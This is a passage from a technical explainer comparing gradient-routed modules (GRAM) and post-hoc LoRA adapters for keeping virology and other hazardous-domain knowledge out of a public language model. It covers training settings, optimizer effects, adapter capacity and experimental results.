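Here $E_1$ is the core MLP, which is always on, and $E_i$ is the small MLP for domain $i$. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off, and it has the same value in every block. A capability profile is a choice of masks. The biosecurity laboratory's version has a 1 for virology and zeros for the other three domains, and the public version has four zeros.

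Adding the outputs of separate MLPs is equivalent to widening a single one, because an MLP's output is a sum over its hidden units. The core MLP has 6,400 hidden units and each module has 640, so with the virology module on, the layer behaves like one MLP with 7,040 units, and the developer can delete the last 640. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues describe the modules as just additional neurons. Each module has 2 × 1,600 × 640 weights per block, or about 49 million across all blocks, which is 6% of the baseline model's size. Roland and colleagues called the method a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts in an earlier conference abstract. However, the experts in GRAM are small and supplement a shared core, whereas DEMix has no core MLP.

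The core weights are all the weights outside the modules, including the attention layers and the embeddings. GRAM reserves no attention heads for virology, whereas SGTM would. When a virology paper updates only the virology module, the attention layers don't change, so the module has to work with the information they already provide.

### Core batches and auxiliary batches

A batch is a group of texts that the training program processes together. In GRAM, each batch comes from a single dataset, and its label determines which weights the model uses to make predictions and which weights the training program updates.

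On a core batch, the program always uses and updates the core weights. In a fraction $p_{\text{cr}}$ of core batches, it also attaches one randomly chosen module to the forward pass. This fraction is called the core robustness, and attaching the module is meant to make the model equally good at general text whether or not a module is on.

On a virology batch, the core and the virology module make the prediction, while the other three modules are off. The program always updates the virology module, and it updates the core weights with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, called the auxiliary spread. When the core weights stay fixed, the core still passes gradients back to the modules in earlier blocks.

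The third setting, the auxiliary factor $p_{\text{af}}$, multiplies how often a domain's batches appear. Virology supplies 0.25% of the training tokens, so a factor of 3 raises its share of the batches to about 0.75%.

For the 800-million-weight model, the auxiliary spread was 0.5, the core robustness 0.2, and the auxiliary factor 3, or 4 for Lisp. Out of 10,000 batches, that gives roughly the following:

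| Batches | Source | Weights that predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,740 | Core data | Core | Core |
| 1,935 | Core data | Core and one random module | Core, and perhaps the attached module |
| 37 | Virology | Core and virology module | Both |
| 38 | Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module only |
| 250 | Other three domains | Core and the matching module | The matching module, and the core half the time |

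So about 75 batches in 10,000 train the virology module on virology, and half of those also update the core weights. The ordinary baseline trains all its weights on virology at the natural rate, which is only 25 batches in 10,000. GRAM's core weights therefore learn from more virology batches than the baseline does, yet with the modules off, GRAM predicts the excluded domains about as badly as a filtered model.

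Blocking half of the updates can't explain that by itself. The module's presence probably also matters. The module is on for every virology batch and learns from all of them, so it soon captures much of what is specific to virology papers, and the core has less error left to correct. The sinks in NULLs keep facts out of the shared backbone in a similar way, without any blocking.

The table includes the word "perhaps" because Roland and colleagues give two accounts of what happens to a module attached to a core batch. In their main description of the algorithm, the program updates the module along with the core. In their appendix on gradient accumulation, core batches update only the core weights. Each module is attached to about 484 core batches in 10,000, so if the program updates attached modules, general text supplies 87% of the virology module's updates. Otherwise, all of its updates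 come from virology text.

### Why each module has its own optimizer

An optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. GRAM has one for the core and one for each module, and runs a module's optimizer only when that module should learn. Roland and colleagues don't explain this choice, but their type of optimizer, AdamW, suggests a good reason.

AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradient is zero can therefore keep moving, because the averages still contain older gradients. In these experiments the two averages keep 90% and 95% of their previous values at each step. If a virology batch produces a gradient after a long gap, and zeros follow, the movement $k$ steps later is proportional to

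$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^{k}}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95^{k}}} \approx 0.447 \times 0.923^{k}$$

Summed over all the steps, the module's movement comes to about 5.84, of which the step on the virology batch contributes only 0.447. With one shared optimizer, about 92% of the movement would therefore happen while the network was training on other text, with no check on whether it still helped with virology.

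AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing needlessly large, which is called weight decay. If applied at all of the roughly 23,000 steps in the 800-million-weight run, weight decay alone would shrink a weight that received no gradients by about 70%. If a module has its own optimizer, its weights shrink only on the steps that also train it.

### Setting the auxiliary spread

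Roland and colleagues tested the settings on Simple Stories, the collection of children's stories with 48 topics. These models have about 26 million weights. The core MLP has 1,856 hidden units and each module 192, so the core plus one module is exactly as wide as the baseline's MLP. The researchers kept the core robustness at 0.5 and varied the auxiliary spread from 0, where the core never learns from auxiliary stories, to 1, where it learns from all of them. The compute ratios at the two ends were:

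| Auxiliary spread | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Raising the spread improves the model at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose, because auxiliary stories also provide some general practice. A core that never learns from them misses that practice and is weaker overall. This explains how the forget ratio can drop to 0.69, below the 0.78 average for models that had never seen the topics, even though there was no further topic knowledge to remove.

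The gap between retain and forget changes surprisingly little across the range, from 0.19 to 0.15. Even when the program blocks no gradients, switching a module off clearly lowers performance on its topic, which supports the idea that the module's presence causes the topic to be learned there. But the separation is shallow. After a little fine-tuning on the lost topics, the model with a spread of 1 scored 0.97 on them, close to the baseline, while the model with a spread of 0 recovered only to 0.78. Blocking seems to affect how easily an attacker can restore the capability more than where it first settles.

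These averages cover topics that behave very differently. The main Simple Stories model used an auxiliary spread of 0.3 and a core robustness of 0.5, and the project page by Roland and colleagues gives its ratios topic by topic:

| Topic | All modules off | That topic's module on |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline or time limit | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.93 |
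| Cultural traditions | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The module for bygone eras has almost no effect. Routing is probably not the cause, because a model trained without stories set in the past also scored 0.90 on them. Such stories presumably need few words or plots that other children's stories lack, so a module has little to store.

### Setting the core robustness

Both extremes of core robustness cause problems. At 0, no module is ever on during a core batch, so the modules aren't trained to preserve performance on general text. At this setting, the Simple Stories model scored 0.98 on core stories with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. Turning on a virology module in such a model would worsen its general performance.

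At a setting of 1, every core batch has a module attached, so the core is never trained on general text by itself. The core-only score fell to 0.79. The same reliance problem spoiled Cloud and colleagues' attempt to remove virology. It would degrade the public version most, because that version has no modules.

Both configurations scored about 0.93 for values between 0.4 and 0.8. GRAM's core has to work both with and without a module, so GRAM trains on a mixture of the two, whereas SGTM switches its reserved weights off for all text labelled as general.

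Raising the core robustness over the whole range lowered the retain ratio from 1.05 to 0.92 and the forget ratio from 0.77 to 0.71. Roland and colleagues attribute the drop in retain performance to weaker specialisation in the modules. They recommend an auxiliary spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2 to 0.5. These ranges come from tiny models trained on children's stories, and no one has published a sweep of either setting on the virology data.

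### Mixing batches within one update

A good update averages over more text than the hardware can process at once, so the program uses gradient accumulation. It processes several micro-batches in turn, adds up their gradients, and only then changes the weights. In the 800-million-weight runs, each update used 672 sequences, which eight processors handled in seven rounds of 96.

Under uniform accumulation, all the micro-batches in an update have the same label and follow the same route. Heterogeneous accumulation mixes labels within an update, so each update looks more like the training data as a whole. With virology at its natural 0.25% of the data and seven micro-batches per update, uniform accumulation would produce an all-virology update about once in 400 updates, while heterogeneous accumulation would include virology about once in 57, in smaller amounts.

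Mixing micro-batches in one update makes routing harder, because the program adds all of a weight's gradients into one running total and can't separate them afterwards. Suppose an update contains one virology micro-batch and six core micro-batches, and the virology module is attached for some of the six. Without a safeguard, gradients from general text enter the module's total and dilute the small contribution from virology. Roland and colleagues are less worried about virology leaking into the core, because the core is large and the auxiliary spread lets it learn from much of the auxiliary data anyway.

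They solve this by freezing modules separately for each micro-batch. If a module should contribute to the prediction but not learn from it, the program runs the module with a detached copy of its weights. The copy gives the same output and passes gradients back to earlier layers, but adds nothing to the module's own accumulated gradient. SGTM also blocks learning at the weights while leaving the gradients to the rest of the network intact.

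Roland and colleagues compared the two kinds of accumulation in models with 200 million weights, using an auxiliary factor of 1 and training each model once with each kind:

| Compute ratio | With uniform accumulation | With heterogeneous accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM on retained domains | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Baseline on the same domains | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GRAM on excluded domains | 0.70 | 0.69 |
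| GRAM on core data | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Baseline on core data | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Heterogeneous accumulation, a detail of the training program, raised GRAM's retain ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its forget ratio almost unchanged. That effect is bigger than most of the differences between GRAM and competing methods.

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's low score under uniform accumulation to dilution of the modules by core text. Dilution can explain only part of the drop, because the baseline has no modules to dilute and its score still fell by 0.24, two thirds as much as GRAM's. AdamW may cause much of the drop that the two share. It divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so an update made of seven virology micro-batches moves the weights hardly further than an update containing one, and much of the virology text is wasted.

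The dilution theory also requires updates from core text to reach the modules. Under uniform accumulation, they can do so only if the program trains attached modules on core batches. Such training matches the main description of the algorithm but contradicts the appendix. The two descriptions could both be right if the older, uniform program updated attached modules on core batches and the heterogeneous one does not. Roland and colleagues suspect that core-robustness training is involved but haven't confirmed the mechanism.

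This history affects how to read GRAM's results at different sizes. In the scaling experiments, GRAM used uniform accumulation in every model below 5 billion weights, while the baseline always used heterogeneous accumulation. The researchers raised GRAM's auxiliary factor to 3 or 4 to compensate. For the 5-billion-weight model they switched GRAM to heterogeneous accumulation but kept the high factor, and its virology ratio jumped to 1.51, compared with 1.01 for filtering. That ratio is better read as a sign that the module got more virology than intended, although taken literally it means that GRAM predicted virology papers as well as the baseline would have after about 50% more training. Roland and colleagues now think that a factor of 1 would be enough with heterogeneous accumulation. In the worked example, that would cut the virology batches from 75 to 25 in 10,000, and 12 or 13 of those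 25 would update the core.

### From four modules to twenty

A developer would probably want to confine more than four subjects. To test larger numbers, Roland and colleagues returned to Simple Stories and trained models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 modules. They took the auxiliary topics in alphabetical order, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. In every model, the auxiliary topics together supplied 20% of the training tokens and the core topics supplied the other 80%.

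The core ratio stayed at about 0.88 throughout, and the retain ratio between 0.89 and 0.91. The forget ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and the elicited forget ratio from about 0.71 to 0.84, both rising modestly as modules were added. The flat core ratio is understandable because the core never trains with more than one module at a time. Nineteen idle modules don't harm a prediction that leaves them out, but they do take up storage. At 1.6 million weights each, twenty modules hold more weights than the rest of the model.

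The rise in the forget ratio is harder to interpret. Each topic's share of the tokens fell from 5% with four modules to 1% with twenty, and Roland and colleagues argue that less data per topic makes isolation harder. The list of topics also changed as it grew, and topics differ widely in how much removal can achieve, as the results for bygone eras show. An experiment that kept the data per topic fixed and scored the same four topics each time would separate these effects. Twenty kinds of children's story also overlap differently from twenty technical fields, since virology and immunology, for example, share far more specialised vocabulary than aliens and deadlines do.

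### Partial access

The mask in the layer equation is 0 or 1 during training, but nothing prevents a developer from using a value in between afterwards. Roland and colleagues replaced the mask of one module in the 800-million-weight model with a number $t$ and kept the others off:

$$h_{\text{out}}(x) = E_1(x) + t\,E_i(x), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

As $t$ rose from 0 to 1, the ratio on the module's own domain rose steadily to about 1, reaching 0.98 for virology, while the core ratio stayed flat. This smooth rise was not guaranteed, because the model had never trained with a module at partial strength. Each MLP layer's output changes in proportion to $t$ for a given input, but that change alters the input to every later block. Researchers already knew that adapters could be scaled this way, and the FT-LoRA adapters behaved similarly here.

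How much turning up a module can improve performance depends on the domain. With only the virology module on, the model scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Turning up the Lisp module therefore takes the model from almost no progress to near the baseline, while turning up the cybersecurity module can raise the score by only about a quarter of the scale.

A developer might use an intermediate setting for a customer with some vetting but not full clearance. The compute ratio gives little guidance on whether that would be wise. A half-strength virology module might supply some technical facts and not others, or it might make the model somewhat more likely to state each of them. If so, a user could probably recover many of the missing facts by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers.

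## How can an adapter added after pre-training hold a capability?

FT-LoRA first trains a complete model on core data, then freezes its weights and trains a small adapter for each auxiliary domain, whereas GRAM trains the core and its modules together. *LoRA* (2021), by Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft, proposed this type of adapter, called low-rank adaptation, as a way to fine-tune very large models with fewer computing resources. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

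LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{in}}}$$

For an input $x$, the layer now computes $Wx + \gamma B(Ax)$. The matrix $A$ reduces the input's $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those into a correction to the layer's output. The constant $\gamma$ scales the correction. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than either dimension of $W$. However large $W$ is, the correction depends on at most $r$ combinations of the inputs and can move the output in at most $r$ independent directions.

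Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the frozen one. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the two thin matrices receive

$$\nabla B = \gamma\, G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla A = \gamma\, B^{\top} G$$

While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $B$. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn.

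The full matrix has $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ weights, and a rank-$r$ adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model, the first matrix of each MLP layer turns 1,600 numbers into 6,400, so it has 10.24 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has 8,000 weights, and a rank-128 adapter has 1.024 million, a tenth of the original.

### What the frozen model must lack

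Deleting an adapter restores the pre-trained weights $W$ exactly. If $W$ never learned virology, the restored model has no more virology capability than a model trained on filtered data. But if $W$ had already learned virology, deleting the adapter removes only the little that the adapter added.

Developers can't use adapters for access control in the most convenient way, which would be to take a finished model that trained on everything, add a virology adapter and withhold that adapter from the public. The frozen weights would already predict virology papers well, so the adapter would have little left to learn, and the public would get nearly all the virology knowledge without it. A developer could instead train an adapter to suppress virology, but anyone with the weights could delete that adapter and recover the knowledge.

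So the base model must be trained on filtered data, and the developer has to decide what to filter before the most expensive stage of training. Roland and colleagues argue that branching from a core-only model works where later unlearning fails because the shared weights never had the capability. When they let unlabelled auxiliary text into the base model's training, deleting the adapters removed much less of the capability.

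### The FT-LoRA recipe

Roland and colleagues train the four sets of adapters separately on the frozen core-only model. Each set corrects the two matrices of every MLP layer and leaves the attention layers alone. With the virology adapters loaded, and the constant terms left out as before, an MLP layer computes

$$y = (W_2 + \gamma B_2A_2)\;\varphi\big((W_1 + \gamma B_1A_1)\,x\big)$$

The developer leaves all the adapters out of the public version and loads the virology set for the biosecurity laboratory. The developer could merge an adapter into $W$ by adding the matrices, but the merged weights would then contain the capability, so access control requires keeping the adapter separate from $W$.

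An adapter changes what the model's existing 6,400 hidden units respond to, whereas a GRAM module adds new ones. The change affects every text the model processes, including text unrelated to viruses, so an adapter trained only on virology papers could make general predictions worse. To guard against this in the laboratory's version, the second phase mixes core data into the auxiliary data, which is called rehearsal. The public version doesn't need rehearsal because the core weights can't change.

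At 800 million weights, the second phase takes only about 2.5% of the training updates. One update covers about 690,000 tokens, so the 40 million tokens of virology are enough for about 58 updates. Roland and colleagues add an equal number of core updates, which makes about 116 for the virology adapters. They double the amount of Lisp, so the four sets of adapters take about 580 of the roughly 23,000 total updates.

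### How much an adapter damages general ability

There is good evidence that adding an adapter can make a model worse at what it could already do. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model with a plain LoRA adapter got better at its new task but substantially worse at its old ones. Penalizing changes from the original model recovered about 4 percentage points on the old tasks, but a stronger penalty also made the adapter learn less, or more slowly. Rehearsal, which mixes old training data with the new, involves a similar compromise.

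Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, usually harms a model's other abilities more than adapters do. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's 7-billion-weight model Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code. On three tests of common sense and school science, the fully fine-tuned model then averaged 54.5%, and a model with rank-256 adapters averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematical text, which in their dataset is mostly ordinary English, the two averages were almost equal.

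*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters damaged a model's original abilities less than full fine-tuning did, even when both fitted the new task equally well, so the difference is not simply because adapters learn less. At high learning rates, however, adapters did more damage. This exception is relevant to FT-LoRA, whose adapters train at the full peak learning rate of pre-training.

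### The core-to-auxiliary ratio

The main setting in FT-LoRA is the core-to-auxiliary ratio, $p_{\text{ca}}$, the number of core batches for each auxiliary batch in the second phase. The 800-million-weight model used a ratio of 1. Roland and colleagues varied it on the children's stories and measured these compute ratios:

| Compute ratio | At the lowest $p_{\text{ca}}$ | At the highest $p_{\text{ca}}$ |
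|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Retain | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Forget | Roughly flat, 0.69 to 0.74 | Roughly flat, 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Elicited forget | Roughly flat, 0.79 to 0.83 | Roughly flat, 0.79 to 0.83 |

More rehearsal makes the model better at general stories and worse at the adapter's topic. Dilution seems a likelier cause of the second effect than lost adapter capacity, the explanation Roland and colleagues give, because the ratio of batches doesn't change how many weights an adapter has. At a ratio of 2, two thirds of the adapter's updates come from core stories, and its few weights have to fit both those stories and the topic.

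Rehearsal also uses compute. The total is fixed, so every batch used to train the adapters is one fewer for the base model. This hardly matters when the second phase is 2.5% of the run. But in the children's stories, 4 of the 48 topics are auxiliary, so if the topics are about equally common, a ratio of 2 gives a quarter of all batches to the second phase. For a developer with scarce auxiliary data, the trade-off would probably be less severe than this sweep suggests.

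The forget ratio stays flat because it depends mostly on weights that the second phase can't change. The researchers switch off an excluded topic's adapter before testing how well the model predicts that topic. This leaves the frozen core, perhaps with an adapter for another topic, and neither was trained on the excluded topic.

GRAM's auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$, differs because it sets how often auxiliary text updates the core. A developer can raise it to improve performance on the retained domains, but this makes removal weaker. To do the same with FT-LoRA, the developer would have to include auxiliary text in pre-training, and deleting the adapters would then no longer remove the capability. A developer who wants the most thorough removal doesn't need this option.

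### Matching the size of a GRAM module

A comparison between GRAM and FT-LoRA would mean little if one had far more weights for virology than the other. Roland and colleagues therefore choose the rank that gives the adapters as many weights as a GRAM module. With $d_{\text{emb}}$ for the width of the model, $d_{\text{mlp}}$ for the hidden units in the core MLP and $d_{\text{aux}}$ for those in the module, the rank is

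$$r = \text{round}\left(\frac{2\,d_{\text{emb}}\,d_{\text{aux}} + d_{\text{aux}} + d_{\text{emb}}}{2\,(d_{\text{emb}} + d_{\text{mlp}})}\right)$$

The numerator counts the weights of one GRAM module in one block, including its constant terms. The denominator is what each unit of rank costs across the two MLP matrices. At 800 million weights this gives

$$r = \text{round}\left(\frac{2 \times 1{,}600 \times 640 + 640 + 1{,}600}{2 \times (1{,}600 + 6{,}400)}\right) = \text{round}(128.14) = 128$$

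At rank 128, the two adapters in a block have $2 \times 128 \times 8{,}000$ weights, or 2.048 million. Over 24 blocks that comes to 49.2 million, about as many as the GRAM module has.

### Fine-tuning a full copy for each domain

FT-Full follows the same two phases without adapters. The developer pre-trains a model on core data, makes a copy for each auxiliary domain, and updates all of the copy's weights in the second phase. The public gets the original model, and the laboratory gets the virology copy. Neither model has trained on nuclear physics papers.

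Training can now change every weight, so general ability is more at risk. At 800 million weights, Roland and colleagues use a fifth of the pre-training learning rate and four core batches for each auxiliary batch. FT-LoRA uses one core batch for each auxiliary batch. Each profile also needs a complete model, so virology takes 800 million weights instead of 49 million.

FT-Full is most useful here as a check on the adapters, because it trains on the domain as late as FT-LoRA does but without the limit on rank. If FT-Full learned virology much better, the adapters would be the likely bottleneck, whereas the late start would be the more likely cause if both did badly. At 800 million weights the two perform similarly, so the rank limit probably does not constrain FT-LoRA at that size.

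### How much an adapter can store

The doubt about capacity comes from experiments by Biderman and colleagues. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, their best adapters, at rank 256, solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems. Full fine-tuning scored about the same after 4 billion tokens and eventually reached 26.3%. The gap was wider in mathematics, where adapters scored 20.3% and full fine-tuning 29.3%. On a much smaller collection of programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens repeated several times, rank-256 adapters matched full fine-tuning at about 50%.

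"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also found that the changes full fine-tuning made to the weight matrices had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, which may explain part of the performance gap between the two methods. The task may not need such a high rank, though, since nothing in full fine-tuning keeps the rank low.

*LoRA Without Regret*, written by John Schulman with Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, examined where adapters fall behind full fine-tuning by measuring loss at ranks from 1 to 512 on several Llama and Qwen models. High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank ones followed it up to a point, then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept learning after that, but each further improvement took more training.

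An adapter's placement matters as well as its size. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than similarly sized adapters on the MLP layers, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit. Adapting only the MLP layers, as FT-LoRA does, therefore looks sound.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly measured how much information adapters store. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it carried $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. If the adapted model could encode a sequence in 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404.

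In a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight. The LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, depending mainly on rank and placement. With about 37,000 trainable weights, MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per weight and attention adapters stored 2.03. The difference was larger in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pre-trained model with half a billion weights, where MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per weight and attention adapters stored 0.53.

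Pre-training the frozen model did not increase how much the adapter could store. Once Tan and colleagues let training adjust the scale of the network's outputs, adapters stored slightly more random tokens on a network of random weights than on a pre-trained one. Random tokens are a special case, though, because nothing a model learns in pre-training helps an adapter store them. A virology adapter, by contrast, has plenty to build on in a model that has already learned biology.

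Studies differ on how rank affects the amount an adapter stores per weight. Tan and colleagues found that it rose with rank, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also finds that a higher rank holds more in total and that every rank has a limit, but it finds that low ranks can be more efficient per weight. The two results are probably compatible, because Tan and colleagues gave each adapter more to learn than it could hold. When the amount to learn is fixed, a large adapter has unused capacity, so it stores less per weight on average.

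### When a low-rank update runs out of room

By a rough estimate, at 2 to 3.4 bits per weight, the 49 million weights of FT-LoRA's virology adapters can hold 98 to 167 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab puts the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token, as measured by a good model's loss. At that rate, memorising all 40 million tokens of virology would take 40 million bits, well within the adapters' capacity. An 800-million-weight model predicts text less well, so it would need more bits per token. At 4 bits per token, the total would be 160 million, close to the most the adapters could hold.

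But the adapters only have to improve on the frozen model's predictions, not memorise the papers, because the frozen model already predicts the ordinary English in them. In the invented example used earlier to explain the compute ratio, the gap in loss was 0.12 nats, or 0.17 bits, per token. Over 40 million tokens, that comes to about 7 million bits, a fourteenth of the lower estimate of what the adapters can hold, so even a gap several times larger would fit.

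A simple way to compare experiments is to divide the number of domain tokens by the number of adapter weights:

| Experiment | Adapter weights | Domain tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-LoRA on the 800-million-weight model | 49 million | 40 million | 0.8 |
| FT-LoRA on the 5-billion-weight model | 351 million | 250 million | 0.7 |
| Biderman and colleagues, rank 256, after 1 billion tokens | 640 million | 1 billion | 1.6 |
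| Biderman and colleagues, rank 256, after 20 billion tokens | 640 million | 20 billion | 31 |

In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, adapter performance became clearly ordered by rank only after the first billion tokens of code, and the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning kept growing after that. FT-LoRA is trained on fewer than a billion tokens. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that using little auxiliary data, and going through it only once, favours adapters.

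Their larger models don't test the limit on what an adapter can hold either. Adapter size and auxiliary data both grow with the model, so tokens per weight hardly change between 800 million and 5 billion weights. A better test would keep the adapter at 49 million weights and raise virology from 0.25% of the training data to 2.5%. That would be 400 million tokens, or about 8 per weight, and memorising them would take more than twice the adapter's highest estimated capacity even at 1 bit per token. It is unknown whether learning virology well would take that much capacity, because Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of the capacity needed is an upper bound.

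A developer who reaches the limit can raise the rank, but the adapter grows with it and eventually has as many weights as the matrix it modifies. For the MLP matrices in the 800-million-weight model, this happens at rank 1,280.

How fast the adapters learn may be a more immediate problem than how much they can hold. FT-LoRA keeps the batch size of pre-training, so the virology adapters get only about 58 updates from virology text, each averaged over 690,000 tokens. Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches can hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank doesn't help. In the random-token experiments, adapters were still storing more after tens of thousands of updates. Smaller batches in the second phase might therefore improve FT-LoRA without more data, but Roland and colleagues don't report trying them.

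### Adapters as restricted gradients

Gradient routing limits which weights a training example can change, while an adapter limits how a weight matrix can change. Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* that the two limits are equivalent in an important class of cases.

Write all the model's weights as one long list $\theta$, with gradient $g$, and choose a fixed matrix $S$ with far fewer rows than columns. One way to train is to compress the gradient to $Sg$, let the optimizer turn that into a short update $\Delta$, and expand the result to $S^{\top}\Delta$ before adding it to $\theta$. The other way is to freeze the weights at their starting values $\theta_0$ and train only a short list $\Lambda$ in

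$$\theta = \theta_0 + S^{\top}\Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = 0 \text{ at the start}$$

This is an adapter. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\Lambda$ is $Sg$, so the optimizer receives the same input in both cases and returns the same $\Delta$. The model's weights therefore move by the same $S^{\top}\Delta$. Because the two models start out identical, they remain identical after every step. The proof covers the optimizer Adam. AdamW, which Roland and colleagues use, needs an adjustment because its weight decay would shrink $\Lambda$ in one case and all of $\theta$ in the other.

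For a LoRA adapter with $A$ frozen and $\gamma = 1$, the effect is easy to write down. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ would change $W$ by $-\eta G$. Training only $B$ changes it by

$$-\eta\, G A^{\top} A$$

The factor $A^{\top}A$ keeps the part of the gradient along the $r$ input directions of $A$ and discards the rest. FT-LoRA trains both matrices, so these directions shift during training and the equivalence is no longer exact, but each step is still restricted in much the same way.

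Gradient masking is another special case. If every row of $S$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, $Sg$ selects the gradients of certain weights, and $S^{\top}$ puts the updates back in their places. Training with such a mask is the same as training an adapter that can add only to those weights. Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024) built adapters this way in *Sparse High Rank Adapters*. They masked the gradients so that only 1 to 2% of a pre-trained model's weights could change, then stored the new values with their positions. On common-sense reasoning tests, these adapters scored up to 2.7% higher than LoRA. An adapter therefore doesn't have to be low-rank, and a developer can make one with gradient masking, which SGTM also uses.

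Restricting the updates worsens results in long training runs. Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues pre-trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 10 billion tokens and reached a perplexity of 12.44 with ordinary training, compared with 13.6 to 13.9 with one-sided adapters of rank 512. They merged the adapters into the model every 200 steps and started new ones, so the total change could reach a much higher rank than 512. The gap therefore can't be explained by limited storage in a single adapter, and is probably due to the restriction on each step.

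The equivalence requires one fixed $S$ and a frozen base. In the routing that Cloud and colleagues describe, the factors that multiply the gradients depend on the data, so each label has its own $S$. GRAM also keeps training the core between virology batches, so its virology module has to work with a core that is still changing, and the core can adjust to the module. An FT-LoRA adapter is trained on top of a finished core, which never adjusts to it.

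## When do the two approaches give similar results?

GRAM trains its virology module a little at a time all through pre-training, while FT-LoRA leaves virology until the core weights are finished and frozen. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, these very different procedures gave nearly the same model. They ran each method three times at 800 million weights, on 16 billion core tokens and about 40 million from each auxiliary domain, and averaged the compute ratios over the five profiles. The ranges are 90% intervals:

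| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 ± 0.047 | 0.824 ± 0.085 | 0.530 ± 0.009 |
| GRAM | 0.959 ± 0.042 | 0.965 ± 0.024 | 0.543 ± 0.007 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.947 ± 0.052 | 0.979 ± 0.026 | 0.514 ± 0.009 |

GRAM and FT-LoRA differ by about 0.01 on the core and retain scores, far less than the uncertainty. The forget scores are precise enough to separate them. A GRAM model keeps slightly more capability in the excluded domains, and an attacker's fine-tuning also recovers slightly more. But the forget gap is only 0.03, or 3% of the baseline's training run, which a developer could ignore for most purposes.

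Filtering's retain score in the table is surprisingly low, averaging 0.82 on the domains it keeps. A model trained from scratch on core and virology data, for example, should learn virology about as well as the baseline does. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four domains, which can help each other. That can't explain why FT-LoRA also beats filtering, since each of its adapters trains on one domain. A likelier cause is uniform gradient accumulation, which every method except the baseline used at this size. At 200 million weights, it cut even the baseline's retain score to 0.76. In the 5-billion-weight runs, which all used heterogeneous accumulation, the filtered model scored 1.01 on virology. So filtering is a good reference here for what a model should lose, but its retain score is too low to be a target for what it should keep.

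The forget average also hides a lot of variation. With only virology switched on, the two methods scored as follows on the domains they were supposed to lack:

| Excluded domain | GRAM | FT-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.72 |

If a domain's score doesn't depend on which other module is on, the overall averages imply virology scores of about 0.69 under GRAM and 0.63 under FT-LoRA. Excluding Lisp, where almost no ability remains, the average forget score would be 0.70 for GRAM and 0.65 for FT-LoRA. On the three scientific subjects, which are the dangerous ones, a model without the relevant module still predicts papers as well as the baseline did about two thirds of the way through training.

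### What the gap consists of

The core data includes general papers from arXiv, a repository of mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, to teach the model what a scientific paper looks like. These are a good control for cybersecurity, whose papers also come from arXiv. The virology papers come from Europe PMC, a biomedical repository, so the model learns much of the vocabulary and style of biomedical research only from the virology set. Some of what Roland and colleagues call virology is therefore probably general biomedicine. This doesn't bias the comparison between GRAM and FT-LoRA, because both are evaluated on the same test.

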